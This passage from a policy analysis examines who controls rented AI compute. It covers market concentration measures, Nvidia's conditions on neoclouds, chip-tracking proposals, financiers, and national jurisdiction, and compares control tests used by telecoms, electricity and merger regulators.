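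The comments were also mainly about cyberattacks. An attacker may need only a few rented servers, which thousands of companies can supply within minutes, but a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of connected chips. Evidence that hackers move easily between providers is therefore of little use in judging whether a frontier developer could.

Not everyone outside government opposed the proposal. In its *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommended going ahead with only the identity checks, because they would help American providers spot potentially malicious customers. It wanted the department to explain more clearly what risk the reports on AI models were meant to address.

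Concern about displacement has since influenced American export policy. Introl, a data-centre contractor, reports in its post *BIS Export Policy Shift* that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to rented chips, by 369 votes to 22.

The Commerce Department acted on its own in November 2026. Its new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also applies if only the customer's ultimate parent company is Chinese. Citing the risk of diversion, the department added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying recipients headquartered in the United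 States.

Attaching the duty to the chip lets the department reach some foreign providers that a rule for American cloud companies would miss. This partly answers the displacement argument, but only for customers linked to a few countries and only where providers depend on controlled chips.

### Why the HHI can't settle the argument

We can't test the displacement argument just by calculating how concentrated the market is, because two markets can have almost the same HHI and offer a refused customer completely different options. A high HHI is therefore not enough to show that a few firms control the compute and that a customer they refuse will have nowhere to go.

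Suppose that a government requires customer checks from every firm with more than 5% of the market. In the first market, four firms have 25% each, so the HHI is 4 × 25² = 2,500. The rule applies to all four and a refused customer has no alternative. In the second market, one firm has 50% and 500 tiny firms have 0.1% each:

HHI = 50² + 500 × 0.1² = 2,500 + 5 = 2,505

The two scores differ by only five points, but the rule now covers just half of the compute. The 500 tiny firms hold the other half and contribute almost nothing to the HHI. This is reasonable for competition policy, since very small firms usually have little influence on prices, but it is a serious defect for oversight because a refused customer would turn to those firms.

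A better measure is coverage, the share of all compute held by firms that must check their customers:

coverage = sum of the shares of all firms subject to the rule

Coverage is 100% in the first market and 50% in the second. Coverage should include only firms that some government actually supervises, wherever they are based. A customer that moves from an American provider to a European one is still covered if the European provider carries out the same checks.

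Coverage alone is not enough, because it doesn't show how the unchecked compute is divided. The second measure needed is the size of the largest unchecked provider, which limits what a refused customer can rent from any one unchecked seller. To see why, add a third market in which one firm has 50% and ten firms have 5% each. The ten are not above the threshold, so coverage is again 50%. Suppose that each market contains 10 million H100-equivalents in total:

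| | Four equal firms | One large firm, 500 tiny ones | One large firm, ten medium ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHI | 2,500 | 2,505 | 2,750 |
| Coverage | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Largest unchecked provider (H100-equivalents) | None | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Time to reach 10²⁶ operations there | – | 288 days | 6 days |

The last row uses Heim and Egan's assumption that a large training run would take 60 days on 48,000 H100s. A customer refused by the large firm in the second market would have to wait more than nine months or combine several tiny providers, which is slow and expensive. In the third market, any of the ten medium firms could finish the run in under a week. The third market poses the greater risk to oversight, even though its HHI is higher.

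The size of the largest unchecked provider overstates what a new customer could rent if that provider has already promised most of its chips to existing tenants. Coverage, like the HHI, depends on which company each chip is assigned to.

The data requirements are different too. A researcher can estimate an HHI without knowing much about small firms, as Akimitsu did when he left out the squared shares of unnamed companies. That omission may barely affect the HHI, but those companies could make up the entire unchecked market. Epoch AI's ownership figures imply that a rule applied only to the five hyperscalers would cover about 71% of AI compute. Whether the remaining 29% is enough for someone to escape the rule depends on who holds it and how much they have free to rent.

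### When many sellers offer the same chips

One reply to both arguments is that counting providers overstates the number of independent sources of compute. Copenhagen Economics' list, for example, has a separate category of "brokers and platforms", which includes the reseller Modal. Atlas Cloud, Salad and ML Foundry appear in both categories.

About a hundred companies remain after removing the brokers and platforms, so the headline figure roughly holds. But their names do not show which of them own their chips, and a count gives a firm with a few hundred GPUs the same weight as Amazon.

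The distinction matters for competition because a reseller has to pay the owner of the chips. It can offer better software or accept a smaller profit, but it can't undercut the owner for long if the owner raises the wholesale price. Ten companies reselling capacity on one owner's chips therefore put much less pressure on prices than ten companies with their own chips.

The reply only partly answers the displacement argument. If a refused customer goes to a reseller that uses Oracle's chips, Oracle can still shut the work down, but it may not know who the customer is. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition pointed out that resellers treat their customer lists as valuable commercial information and risk losing business if they share them with the infrastructure's owner. Many companies may therefore still need to identify customers, even if only a few can cut them off.

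Providers that do own their chips can also be less independent than they look. Besides investing in CoreWeave, Nvidia has given smaller providers early access to new chips, as Meyers and Bourreau describe. This helps Nvidia avoid depending on a few very large customers and has probably made the cloud market more competitive, but some of the new competitors rely on Nvidia's continued goodwill.

### Why more competition makes oversight harder

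Competition authorities generally want to make it easier for new firms to enter and for customers to switch, but both changes could make it harder to oversee AI through a few cloud companies. If the four equal firms in the first market each lose 10 percentage points of market share to 40 new firms, which end up with 1% each, the HHI falls from 2,500 to 940. A competition authority would regard that as a great success. But coverage under the 5% rule falls from 100% to 60%, and the government would have to supervise 44 firms instead of four to restore full coverage.

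Easier switching has a similar effect. Meyers and Bourreau explain that the EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to stop charging customers for switching by 12 January 2027. The rule is meant to keep customers from being trapped with one provider, but it will also make leaving cheaper for a customer that objects to identity checks. That customer will still have to do the technical work of moving, such as learning a new provider's tools, which may slow it down more than the fees did.

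Public investment adds more alternatives. The European Commission plans up to five AI "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced chips, according to Copenhagen Economics. Each would have enough capacity for a training run at the 10²⁶ threshold. If European governments required checks there, the new sites would increase competition without reducing coverage.

A government could respond to a more competitive market by extending the checks to every provider, but the fixed cost might drive small firms out and undo some of the competition. One member of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition estimated that a small company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up an identification programme. The Commerce Department had estimated that each check would cost about $39. The coalition had an interest in a high figure, and its members had in mind rules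 that would apply to all foreign customers.

A rule based on capacity would reduce the conflict. Suppose a government required checks from every provider with more than 20,000 H100-equivalents, whatever its market share. No unchecked provider could then exceed that size, however many small firms entered the market. Supervisors would have to add companies only as they became big enough to host large projects, and small providers would have no new costs.

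The number of companies involved depends on how competition develops. If Meyers and Bourreau are right that smaller firms are entering mainly to run models, the number able to host a frontier training run may stay small enough to oversee even as the total number of sellers grows. That would help supporters of oversight but weaken the economists' case for leaving the market alone, because developers of the largest models would still have few providers to choose from.

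## The case that control lies with chip makers, financiers or states

Supporters of customer checks and their critics disagree about how many cloud companies matter, but both look for control among the companies that rent out compute. Other writers think control lies with chip makers, financiers or states. A cloud company can rent out only the chips that someone agrees to sell it, usually buys them with someone else's money, and can operate only where governments allow it.

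Some proponents of this view think chip suppliers control compute, while others think investors and lenders do, or governments. All of these groups have real power over who gets compute. But a company that can decide whether a data centre gets chips may be unable to see or stop whoever is using them two years later.

### Concentration along the chip supply chain

Akimitsu traces AI's supply chain from finished models and cloud services back through chips to electricity and refined minerals. Using figures as of July 2026, he calculates the HHI for as many steps as he can. Cloud infrastructure scores 1,410, below the American threshold of 1,800, but the steps in making a chip score far higher.

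| Step | Largest share | HHI | Equal-firm equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI accelerators | about 86% (one firm) | 7,396 to 7,592* | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

*Calculated here from the 86% share. Akimitsu gives no HHI for this step.

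High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it, and shares of 57%, 22% and 21% would produce the concentration score of 4,174. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines print the finest circuits.

Like the cloud figure, these scores are lower bounds, because Akimitsu leaves out the squared shares of unnamed companies. The omission makes little difference in highly concentrated markets. TSMC's 90% share of packaging contributes 90² = 8,100 points, and even if a single rival held the other 10%, the score would rise only to 8,200. The range for accelerators is calculated in the same way, with one firm's 86% share contributing 7,396 points and the remaining 14% adding at most 196.

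He also gives each figure one of four confidence labels. "Measured" figures are primary counts or official statistics, such as the US Geological Survey's figures for gallium, a metal used in chips. "Derived" figures are calculated from measured ones. "Modeled" figures are documented estimates with stated assumptions. "Proxy" figures stand in for something he couldn't observe, as cloud revenue does for computing capacity. The labels help here because several chip figures come from market analysts rather than audited counts.

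Concentration does rise towards the chip factories, but probably less steeply than the comparison with cloud suggests. Akimitsu's cloud figure covers all cloud infrastructure, including storage and ordinary websites. Using such a broad market lowers the cloud score and so widens the gap with chips, although he argues that it makes his gradient an understatement. A figure for AI compute alone might well be higher, though it would have to be extraordinarily high to match packaging or lithography.

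Akimitsu concludes that competition authorities can do little about the most concentrated steps, because most are foreign or state-controlled. An American merger review can't create a second maker of lithography machines. He therefore expects governments to rely on export controls and industrial policy. Nvidia is an important exception because it is American and subject to American competition law.

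A supplier can use its position by raising the price or by refusing to sell. Akimitsu shows that the effect of a price rise depends on how much of the final cost the input accounts for:

% rise in product cost ≈ input's share of cost × % rise in input price

Gallium is a negligible part of the cost of a chip, so even a large price rise barely matters, but a factory that can't get any gallium may have to stop. Akimitsu cites an Epoch AI estimate that servers, by contrast, make up 60% of the cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, so a 10% increase in their price would raise the total by about 6%. The maker of the chips inside them can therefore hurt a cloud company by raising prices or by withholding supply.

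As Akimitsu acknowledges, a high share doesn't guarantee that power, because a large buyer may be able to push back. The hyperscalers are very large buyers, and several design their own chips. Nvidia's power is probably greatest over neoclouds, which are smaller and have fewer alternatives.

### How one supplier can decide which neoclouds grow

When demand exceeds supply, Nvidia chooses which orders to fill first, and therefore which neoclouds can meet their contracts. A neocloud often signs up a large customer, borrows against the contract, and needs its chips by an agreed date to start earning. If they arrive six months late, it still owes interest and may lose the customer. Google can use its own TPUs instead, but a neocloud whose customers have written their software for Nvidia chips has no alternative.

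Nvidia has begun to attach conditions to that choice. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that neoclouds must name their customers, and say how much capacity each needs, before Nvidia allocates chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre meant for them falls behind schedule. The company declined to comment and has not published the terms.

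Other reported conditions concern China. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that Nvidia has told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud companies in that region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

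These conditions are in effect a private know-your-customer rule run by the chip seller. They cover foreign neoclouds that an American law might not reach, and a growing company has a strong reason to comply because it will want the next generation of chips too. This is the best evidence for the argument that control lies with chip makers.

But a customer list shows only who has signed a contract with the neocloud. Nebius's list would name Microsoft as the tenant at Vineland, but not anyone who rents those chips from Microsoft. The list also covers customers at the time of the order, while the chips may stay in service for years. The 51% rule doesn't involve checking customers, and a company could meet it with almost half its revenue coming from China.

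Nvidia's main penalty, refusing a neocloud's next order, is also blunt. It might punish a company with 50,000 GPUs, and all its customers, because of one tenant with 2,000. Nvidia can't close that tenant's account because it doesn't operate the data centre. The penalty matters less to a neocloud that has stopped expanding or can buy from another chip maker. Nvidia also has mixed motives, since it profits from every chip it sells and owns shares in some of the neoclouds that compete for them.

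### Proposals to track the chips

Several American lawmakers want to extend control beyond the sale by requiring checks on where exported chips are. The Chip Security Act would apply these checks to advanced AI chips and let the Commerce Department require either tracking or inventories, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

The most ambitious method is ping-based location verification. A server at a known location sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper limit on the distance:

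maximum distance = ½ × signal speed × round-trip time

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if a server sends a chip a message over fibre and gets a reply one millisecond later, the chip can't be more than about 100 kilometres away. The true distance is usually shorter because cables bend and equipment adds delays. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area.

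Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is enough to show that a chip has moved from Malaysia to Shanghai, but it may not be enough to distinguish a data centre in Singapore, which is only about 30 miles across, from one just over the border in Malaysia.

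CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, finds that a system of pings backed by physical inspections would be feasible, at a "non-trivial" cost. Such a system would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. But the report also finds significant shortcomings, which it says have received too little attention. It recommends letting companies try different methods before the department makes any of them compulsory. Because chips change hands, it also recommends that one body keep track of where each chip should be, and that an independent organisation run the servers.

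The industry has publicly disagreed about whether chip tracking is practical, and Nvidia has apparently been more positive in private. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing.

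On 4 December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, agreed on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, Faisal notes.

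The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department could choose pings or accept periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence, so inspections need to be random or at very short notice.

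Nvidia is tightening its controls before the law requires it to. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It gave no start date. It is also appointing a compliance chief who will report to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). Voltgrid News reports that Fleet Intelligence covers 100,000 GPUs, about as many as the EU plans to install in one of its gigafactories.

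Tracking would help governments find smuggled chips, but it wouldn't show who is using a chip. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three measures, wants tags so that officials can "tell what country it goes to". If a barred customer rents chips over the internet from an approved data centre in Malaysia, the tags will correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia. The AI Overwatch Act, another of the three measures, separately addresses remote use by Chinese companies, but enforcing it would still require knowing who the customer is.

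### What investors and guarantors get for their money

Neoclouds need billions of dollars before they earn anything from a new data centre, so investors and lenders help decide which projects go ahead. Chip makers and hyperscalers now provide some of the financial support themselves through shareholdings, promises to buy capacity, and guarantees, and these arrangements give them different kinds of power.

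In January 2026 Nvidia bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's Class A shares at $87.20 each, according to the companies' announcement. Under the share structure described in CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus, Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares, which the founders mostly hold, carry ten. Nvidia's shareholding gives it a financial interest in CoreWeave's success and gives the two managements a good reason to talk, but it doesn't give Nvidia enough votes to run the company, or the access to the machines that an operator has.

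Nvidia has promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 13 April 2032, subject to conditions. CoreWeave's September 2025 filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission gives the order an initial value of $6.3 billion. CoreWeave's other customers have priority, so Nvidia can't use the promise to push them out and would gain the right to use only the chips that nobody else had wanted.

Nvidia's promise to buy unsold capacity could make oversight a little easier. A neocloud with an empty data hall may be tempted to accept a customer that won't answer questions about itself. If Nvidia has to pay for the empty hall, the neocloud loses much less money by refusing that customer. The size of the effect depends on the price Nvidia pays and the conditions under which it must buy.

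Google has supported neoclouds by guaranteeing rent. In August 2025 TeraWulf, which used to specialise in cryptocurrency and now also builds AI data centres, announced that it would lease space in New York State to the neocloud Fluidstack. Google agreed to back about $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations, which made it easier for TeraWulf to borrow. In return, Google received the right to buy shares that would give it about 14% of TeraWulf.

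Without a guarantee like this, lenders might have refused to finance the buildings or charged much more. Google could therefore influence whether the project happened and which neocloud got the space. But a guarantor has to pay only if the tenant defaults. While Fluidstack pays its rent, Google can't learn who is using the chips from the guarantee alone. Google's shares would also be in the landlord rather than the neocloud.

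Lenders can have stronger rights. CoreWeave's prospectus describes large loans secured on the assets of the subsidiaries that hold its chips and customer contracts. Before agreeing to such a loan, a lender will look closely at the main customer, whose payments will repay it. After a default, the lender may be able to take over the assets or have them sold. But both powers concern payment, so the lender has no financial reason to intervene if a customer pays on time while training a dangerous model, unless the loan agreement includes a relevant condition.

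The exception is a financier that is also the tenant, as Microsoft is for the Nebius chips at Vineland. Microsoft's money helped make the data centre possible, but its power to choose the users comes from the rental agreement. Adding up investments would therefore be a poor measure of who controls compute. A $2 billion shareholding and a $2 billion rental contract can look similar in a list of deals, but normally only the tenant decides what runs on the machines.

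### Three levels of national control

Governments are, in principle, the strongest candidates for control because they can block chip sales, seize buildings and give orders to companies. They have also shown they are willing to cut off supplies. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, so production has an HHI of 9,804 by country. China introduced export licences for the metal in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu reports that the price outside China then rose sharply.

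Counting countries instead of companies can make concentration look much higher. Akimitsu calculates an HHI of about 490, which is very low, for the organisations that produced frontier models in 2025. Frontier-model developers grouped by nationality score about 5,539 in the provisional data for 2026, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese.

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, propose a more detailed way to assess which country controls AI compute. They separate three levels: how much compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips.

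The Nebius installation in Paris shows how the levels can differ. The chips are on French territory, so France scores well on location. The cloud company is Dutch, while the chips and the building's owner, Equinix, are American. All three governments could claim some authority over the machines.

The researchers collected data on nine cloud companies: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. Together they hold about 70% of the global public cloud market. The researchers counted cloud regions, which are clusters of connected data centres in one area, and recorded which ones offered AI chips.

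They found 225 regions, and the 132 that had AI chips were spread across 33 countries. The United States had 26 of these AI regions, China 22 and the EU 27. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that Brazil was the only South American country with an AI region, and South Africa the only African one. Nine of the 33 countries had only chips suited to running models rather than training them. Most of the chips came from Nvidia.

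The researchers' strictest definition of compute sovereignty requires domestic companies to operate data centres on the country's own territory. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualified. Even this definition doesn't require domestic chips, which most European countries couldn't supply.

A count of regions is a poor guide to the amount of compute, because a region with 500 chips counts the same as one with 100,000. In the group's earlier census, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins found 27 regions with GPUs in China and 22 in the United States as of October 2023. But eight of the world's nine regions with H100s, the most powerful chips they looked for, were American, and China had none. The researchers also interviewed cloud company staff and other experts, none of whom was willing or able to give the number of chips in each region.

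Both censuses leave out most neoclouds and all private clusters. This is reasonable for a study of the largest public providers, and the researchers acknowledge that smaller local companies may add meaningful capacity. But the omission is serious for oversight, because a customer refused by a large provider might turn to one of the companies left out.

### How far a home government's law reaches

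A government can usually regulate a data centre on its own territory. Under the nationality principle in international law, it can also claim authority over its own companies when they act abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to find out how much foreign compute the United States could reach this way.

Researchers collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, in 123 countries, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, American companies' share of investment was 56%. Chinese companies operated 5% of all projects by value, though the researchers think this figure is too low because information on projects in China is scarce.

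Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment, so the true American share could be anywhere from 48%, if none of those operators were American, to 84%, if all were. Investment is also only a rough measure of compute, since building costs vary and many of the projects were not specifically for AI.

The study also uses "operator" broadly. Its initial list of American operators includes Equinix, which may provide the building and power while another company runs the chips. The US government could give Equinix orders about its building in Paris, but Equinix would be less able than Nebius to identify who was renting the GPUs inside.

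The US CLOUD Act of 2018 applies the nationality principle by allowing American law enforcement to require American companies to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored. According to the newsletter article *Sovereign Compute*, Microsoft's French subsidiary told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that it couldn't guarantee to keep data stored in France from American authorities. Many countries are exposed to such laws because the United States accounts for 87% of cloud computing exports, by the World Bank's estimate. Companies such as Microsoft and Google now sell "sovereign" services to worried governments, but Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these often change the form of a customer's dependence on foreign suppliers.

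The CLOUD Act lets investigators demand records, which is a much narrower power than continuous control over computing. Investigators have to know which company to ask, and the company has to hold the information. If Microsoft rents capacity to a reseller, its records may show the reseller's name but not the end user's. Richardson and colleagues also point out that a legal claim becomes control only if the government can enforce it or the company cooperates. A host country may make its own conflicting demand, which it can enforce more easily because it can send police to the data center.

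American export law now covers data centres that are foreign on the first two Oxford levels, based on the third, the nationality of the chip supplier. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, an overseas data centre needs a licence if it supplies Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million points of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in US export rules. An H100 has about 15,800 points, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027 to comply, according to Faisal.

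This is the strongest example of a state using its position in the chip supply chain to influence who may later use compute. A Malaysian company that wants more American chips has good reason to obey a rule made in Washington. But the chips' American origin doesn't let the Commerce Department see who the company's customers are. To apply the rule, someone at the data centre still has to find out who is renting the chips, whether that customer is headquartered in China, and how much compute it uses.

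## Which test of control to apply to a rented chip

Nebius owns the chips at Vineland but Microsoft has the right to use them, so a measure of concentration could attribute them to either company. People can therefore agree on who owns AI chips and still disagree about who controls them.

There is no standard way to decide who controls a rented AI chip. But regulators in other industries have faced the same problem for decades, because phone companies sell calls on networks they don't own and traders sell electricity from other companies' power plants. Merger authorities have also had to decide when one company controls another without owning it. These regulators and merger authorities settled on different tests, mostly because they had different purposes.

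### Mobile resellers and their host networks

Many American phone brands are mobile virtual network operators (MVNOs), which have no network of their own. They buy service wholesale from a company such as Verizon and sell it under their own names, much as Modal resells Oracle's chips. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, has generally counted an MVNO's customers under the host network when measuring concentration, so twenty new resellers on Verizon's network would not by themselves make the market look less concentrated.

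Counting by host is partly a matter of convenience. The FCC (2022) estimates the number of mobile customers from the phone numbers that providers report having assigned, and resellers don't take numbers of their own. The FCC can't give an exact count of resellers, since they hold no licences and many are private companies that publish no figures. A compute regulator that counted by host would similarly need data only from the companies that own the chips.

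The convention works less well when a reseller starts to build its own network. DISH, a satellite television company, bought the Boost Mobile brand and its roughly nine million customers in 2020. It served them on T-Mobile's network and later signed a deal to use AT&T's too. It was also building a 5G network, which it said covered 20% of the US population by June 2022. A Boost customer could therefore be on any of three networks. The cable company Altice also relied on a host network for its mobile service, but it had permission to obtain phone numbers directly, so a count based on phone numbers could treat it differently from other resellers.

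Some economists and officials think the convention understates competition. In *Competition in Wireless Telecommunications*, a study included in a merger filing, Connolly (2018) urged the FCC to take account of "hybrid" resellers that own part of their network. FCC staff relied on competition from cable companies' resale brands when they approved T-Mobile's $4.3 billion purchase of assets from a smaller network, UScellular. Casper (2025) reported that rural carriers and labour unions called this a flawed view of competition. The FCC's 2024 market report had found that mobile concentration was still high, but the incoming chairman, Brendan Carr, promised to "correct course" in the next one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Fiber, Fixed Wireless Connections Rose in 2023*.

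Both sides of that dispute assume that the host is stronger than the reseller, which is usually true of phone networks. At Vineland, the reseller, Microsoft, is far stronger than its host, Nebius, yet the FCC's convention would count the chips there under Nebius. The convention suits Modal and Oracle much better than it suits a hyperscaler that rents from a neocloud.

### Who decides when contracted power is sold

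Electricity regulation offers a closer parallel. A power company in the United States can sell at market prices only if it cannot push those prices up, so the regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), has to know how much generating capacity each company controls. Under the test in FERC's Order No. 697, issued in 2007, a company controls a power plant if it controls the decisions about sales, including "how and when power generated by these facilities will be sold".

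FERC attributes a plant's capacity to its owner unless a contract has transferred control to another company. It doesn't go by what the contract is called, and it declined to list clauses that always or never transfer control. A hired manager who follows the owner's instructions normally has no control. But in an earlier case, FERC treated a plant manager as a utility in its own right, partly because the manager made decisions about wholesale sales.

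The Vineland deal closely resembles a tolling agreement, a type of power plant contract. According to the energy company Sempra, the customer in such an agreement generally has complete discretion over sales of the plant's output and takes the commercial risk, while the owner typically receives a flat payment. Microsoft likewise owes Nebius the contract price whether or not it uses the chips. Under FERC's test, most of the capacity at Vineland would probably count as Microsoft's.

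Another utility, Duke, pointed out that a customer with the right to a plant's output may still be unable to keep that output off the market if the owner can sell whatever the customer leaves unused. For compute, the equivalent question is whether Nebius is allowed to rent out chips that Microsoft leaves idle. Nebius describes the capacity as dedicated, which suggests that it isn't, but only the contract can confirm this.

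FERC also had to deal with confidential contracts. It requires a seller to declare whether any contract transfers control of a plant, and to name the companies that have control and how much each has, but it decided against making companies file every contract. The seller must also seek a "letter of concurrence" from the other parties, and FERC can ask for the contract if they disagree. A compute regulator could copy this with fairly little effort, because the companies that signed a rental contract already know its terms, which outsiders mostly have to guess.

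When several companies might control a plant in different circumstances, FERC may attribute the same capacity to more than one of them as a precaution. This works when a regulator examines one seller at a time, but it causes problems in an HHI, where the shares have to add up to 100%.

FERC's test identifies the company that could hold back supply and raise the price. It doesn't cover what households do with their electricity, because FERC doesn't need to know that. Applied to AI, the test therefore wouldn't help an official who wants to know what a customer is doing with 50,000 chips.

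### Control of a company in merger law

Merger authorities ask who controls a company, not who controls a particular machine. Under the EU's Merger Regulation of 2004, control means the possibility of exercising decisive influence over a company through rights, contracts or any other means. The European Commission therefore doesn't have to show that anyone has exercised that influence. The definition also covers a right to use a company's assets, so a lease can give control without any purchase of shares.

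The Commission's 2008 guidance narrows this considerably. A contract must give the same kind of power over management and resources as buying the company would, and it must last a very long time. If a deal covers only some assets, those assets must amount to a business with its own turnover. Under the guidance, a major long-term supply contract can also make a company so dependent that the other party has decisive influence, usually where the two are linked by shareholdings or something similar. Microsoft's five-year right to one site in New Jersey is unlikely to give it control of Nebius as a whole, because Nebius has other sites and other customers.

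British merger law covers weaker forms of control. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's merger regulator, distinguishes three levels of control over a company's commercial policy. Material influence is the ability to affect the policy significantly, de facto control is the ability to determine it, and a controlling interest is outright legal control. The CMA can review a deal that gives a buyer a higher level of control than it had. Under UK guidance, the CMA normally presumes that a shareholding of more than 25% gives material influence, because such a shareholder can block special resolutions. It can also find material influence in much smaller holdings or in a contract.

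### What the CMA found about compute supply

The CMA applied these levels to AI in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), its decision on whether Microsoft had come to control OpenAI. The CMA opened the case in December 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and then took him back with Microsoft's support. By then Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI. It had no right to appoint a director, but it had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property and had been OpenAI's only supplier of compute.

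The CMA treated compute supply as a possible source of control in its own right, alongside investment and intellectual property. It reasoned that a compute contract, especially an exclusive one, can give the supplier material influence or even control over an AI developer. The test is whether the developer depends on the supplier so heavily that the supplier can influence or determine the developer's commercial policy.

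Internal documents from both companies suggested that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI in this way. The CMA's published text omits most of the details for commercial confidentiality, but it does show that Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds. Three months later, Meyers and Bourreau concluded that there was limited evidence of hyperscalers unduly constraining AI developers' choices. The CMA's evidence deserves more weight for this partnership, because the CMA could demand documents from both companies, while Meyers and Bourreau were judging the whole sector.

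Even so, the CMA found no change of control. Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, as Microsoft acknowledged, and by 2025 that influence was high. But OpenAI had raised money from other investors, made deals with third parties and obtained compute elsewhere, so Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's policy. Altman's return didn't change this assessment, because OpenAI's staff and executives had also put pressure on the board. The CMA therefore had no jurisdiction, but it said this did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. In June 2024, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, had announced that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI under EU rules either.

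Timing may have influenced the result. In January 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity. It remained the sole supplier for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. For new capacity, it kept only a right of first refusal, which let it offer to supply the compute before OpenAI could turn to anyone else. Microsoft also let OpenAI build extra capacity with others, which made possible the Stargate data-centre project with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. The CMA stressed that these changes reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal as well. A change to a supply contract can alter who controls a company without any shares changing hands.

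The CMA's decision is the fullest official account so far of how a compute supplier can gain power over a customer. But the CMA did not have to decide whether the chips OpenAI was using counted as Microsoft's or OpenAI's. It found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control, so a count of compute has to keep the two companies separate, even though the influence came largely from the chips. A finding of control would have allowed the count to combine them.

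### Ownership thresholds of 25% and 50%

Tests of influence are slow to apply. The CMA took fifteen months to review one partnership, and a cloud company with thousands of customers to check can't examine each one that way. Rules for customer checks therefore tend to use a fixed percentage.

Egan and Heim's scheme, like the American bank rule, uses a 25% ownership threshold to identify a customer's owners. If five founders own 20% each, none reaches the threshold, which is why the bank rule also requires the name of someone who runs the company.

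American sanctions and export rules use 50% for a different purpose, to decide when a restriction on one company extends to another. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025. The rule followed the approach of the Treasury's 50% rule for sanctions, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's note *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). The Affiliates Rule restricts any company that is at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more companies on the Entity List (BIS, 2025). It adds listed owners' stakes together, so a company owned 30% by one and 25% by another is restricted.

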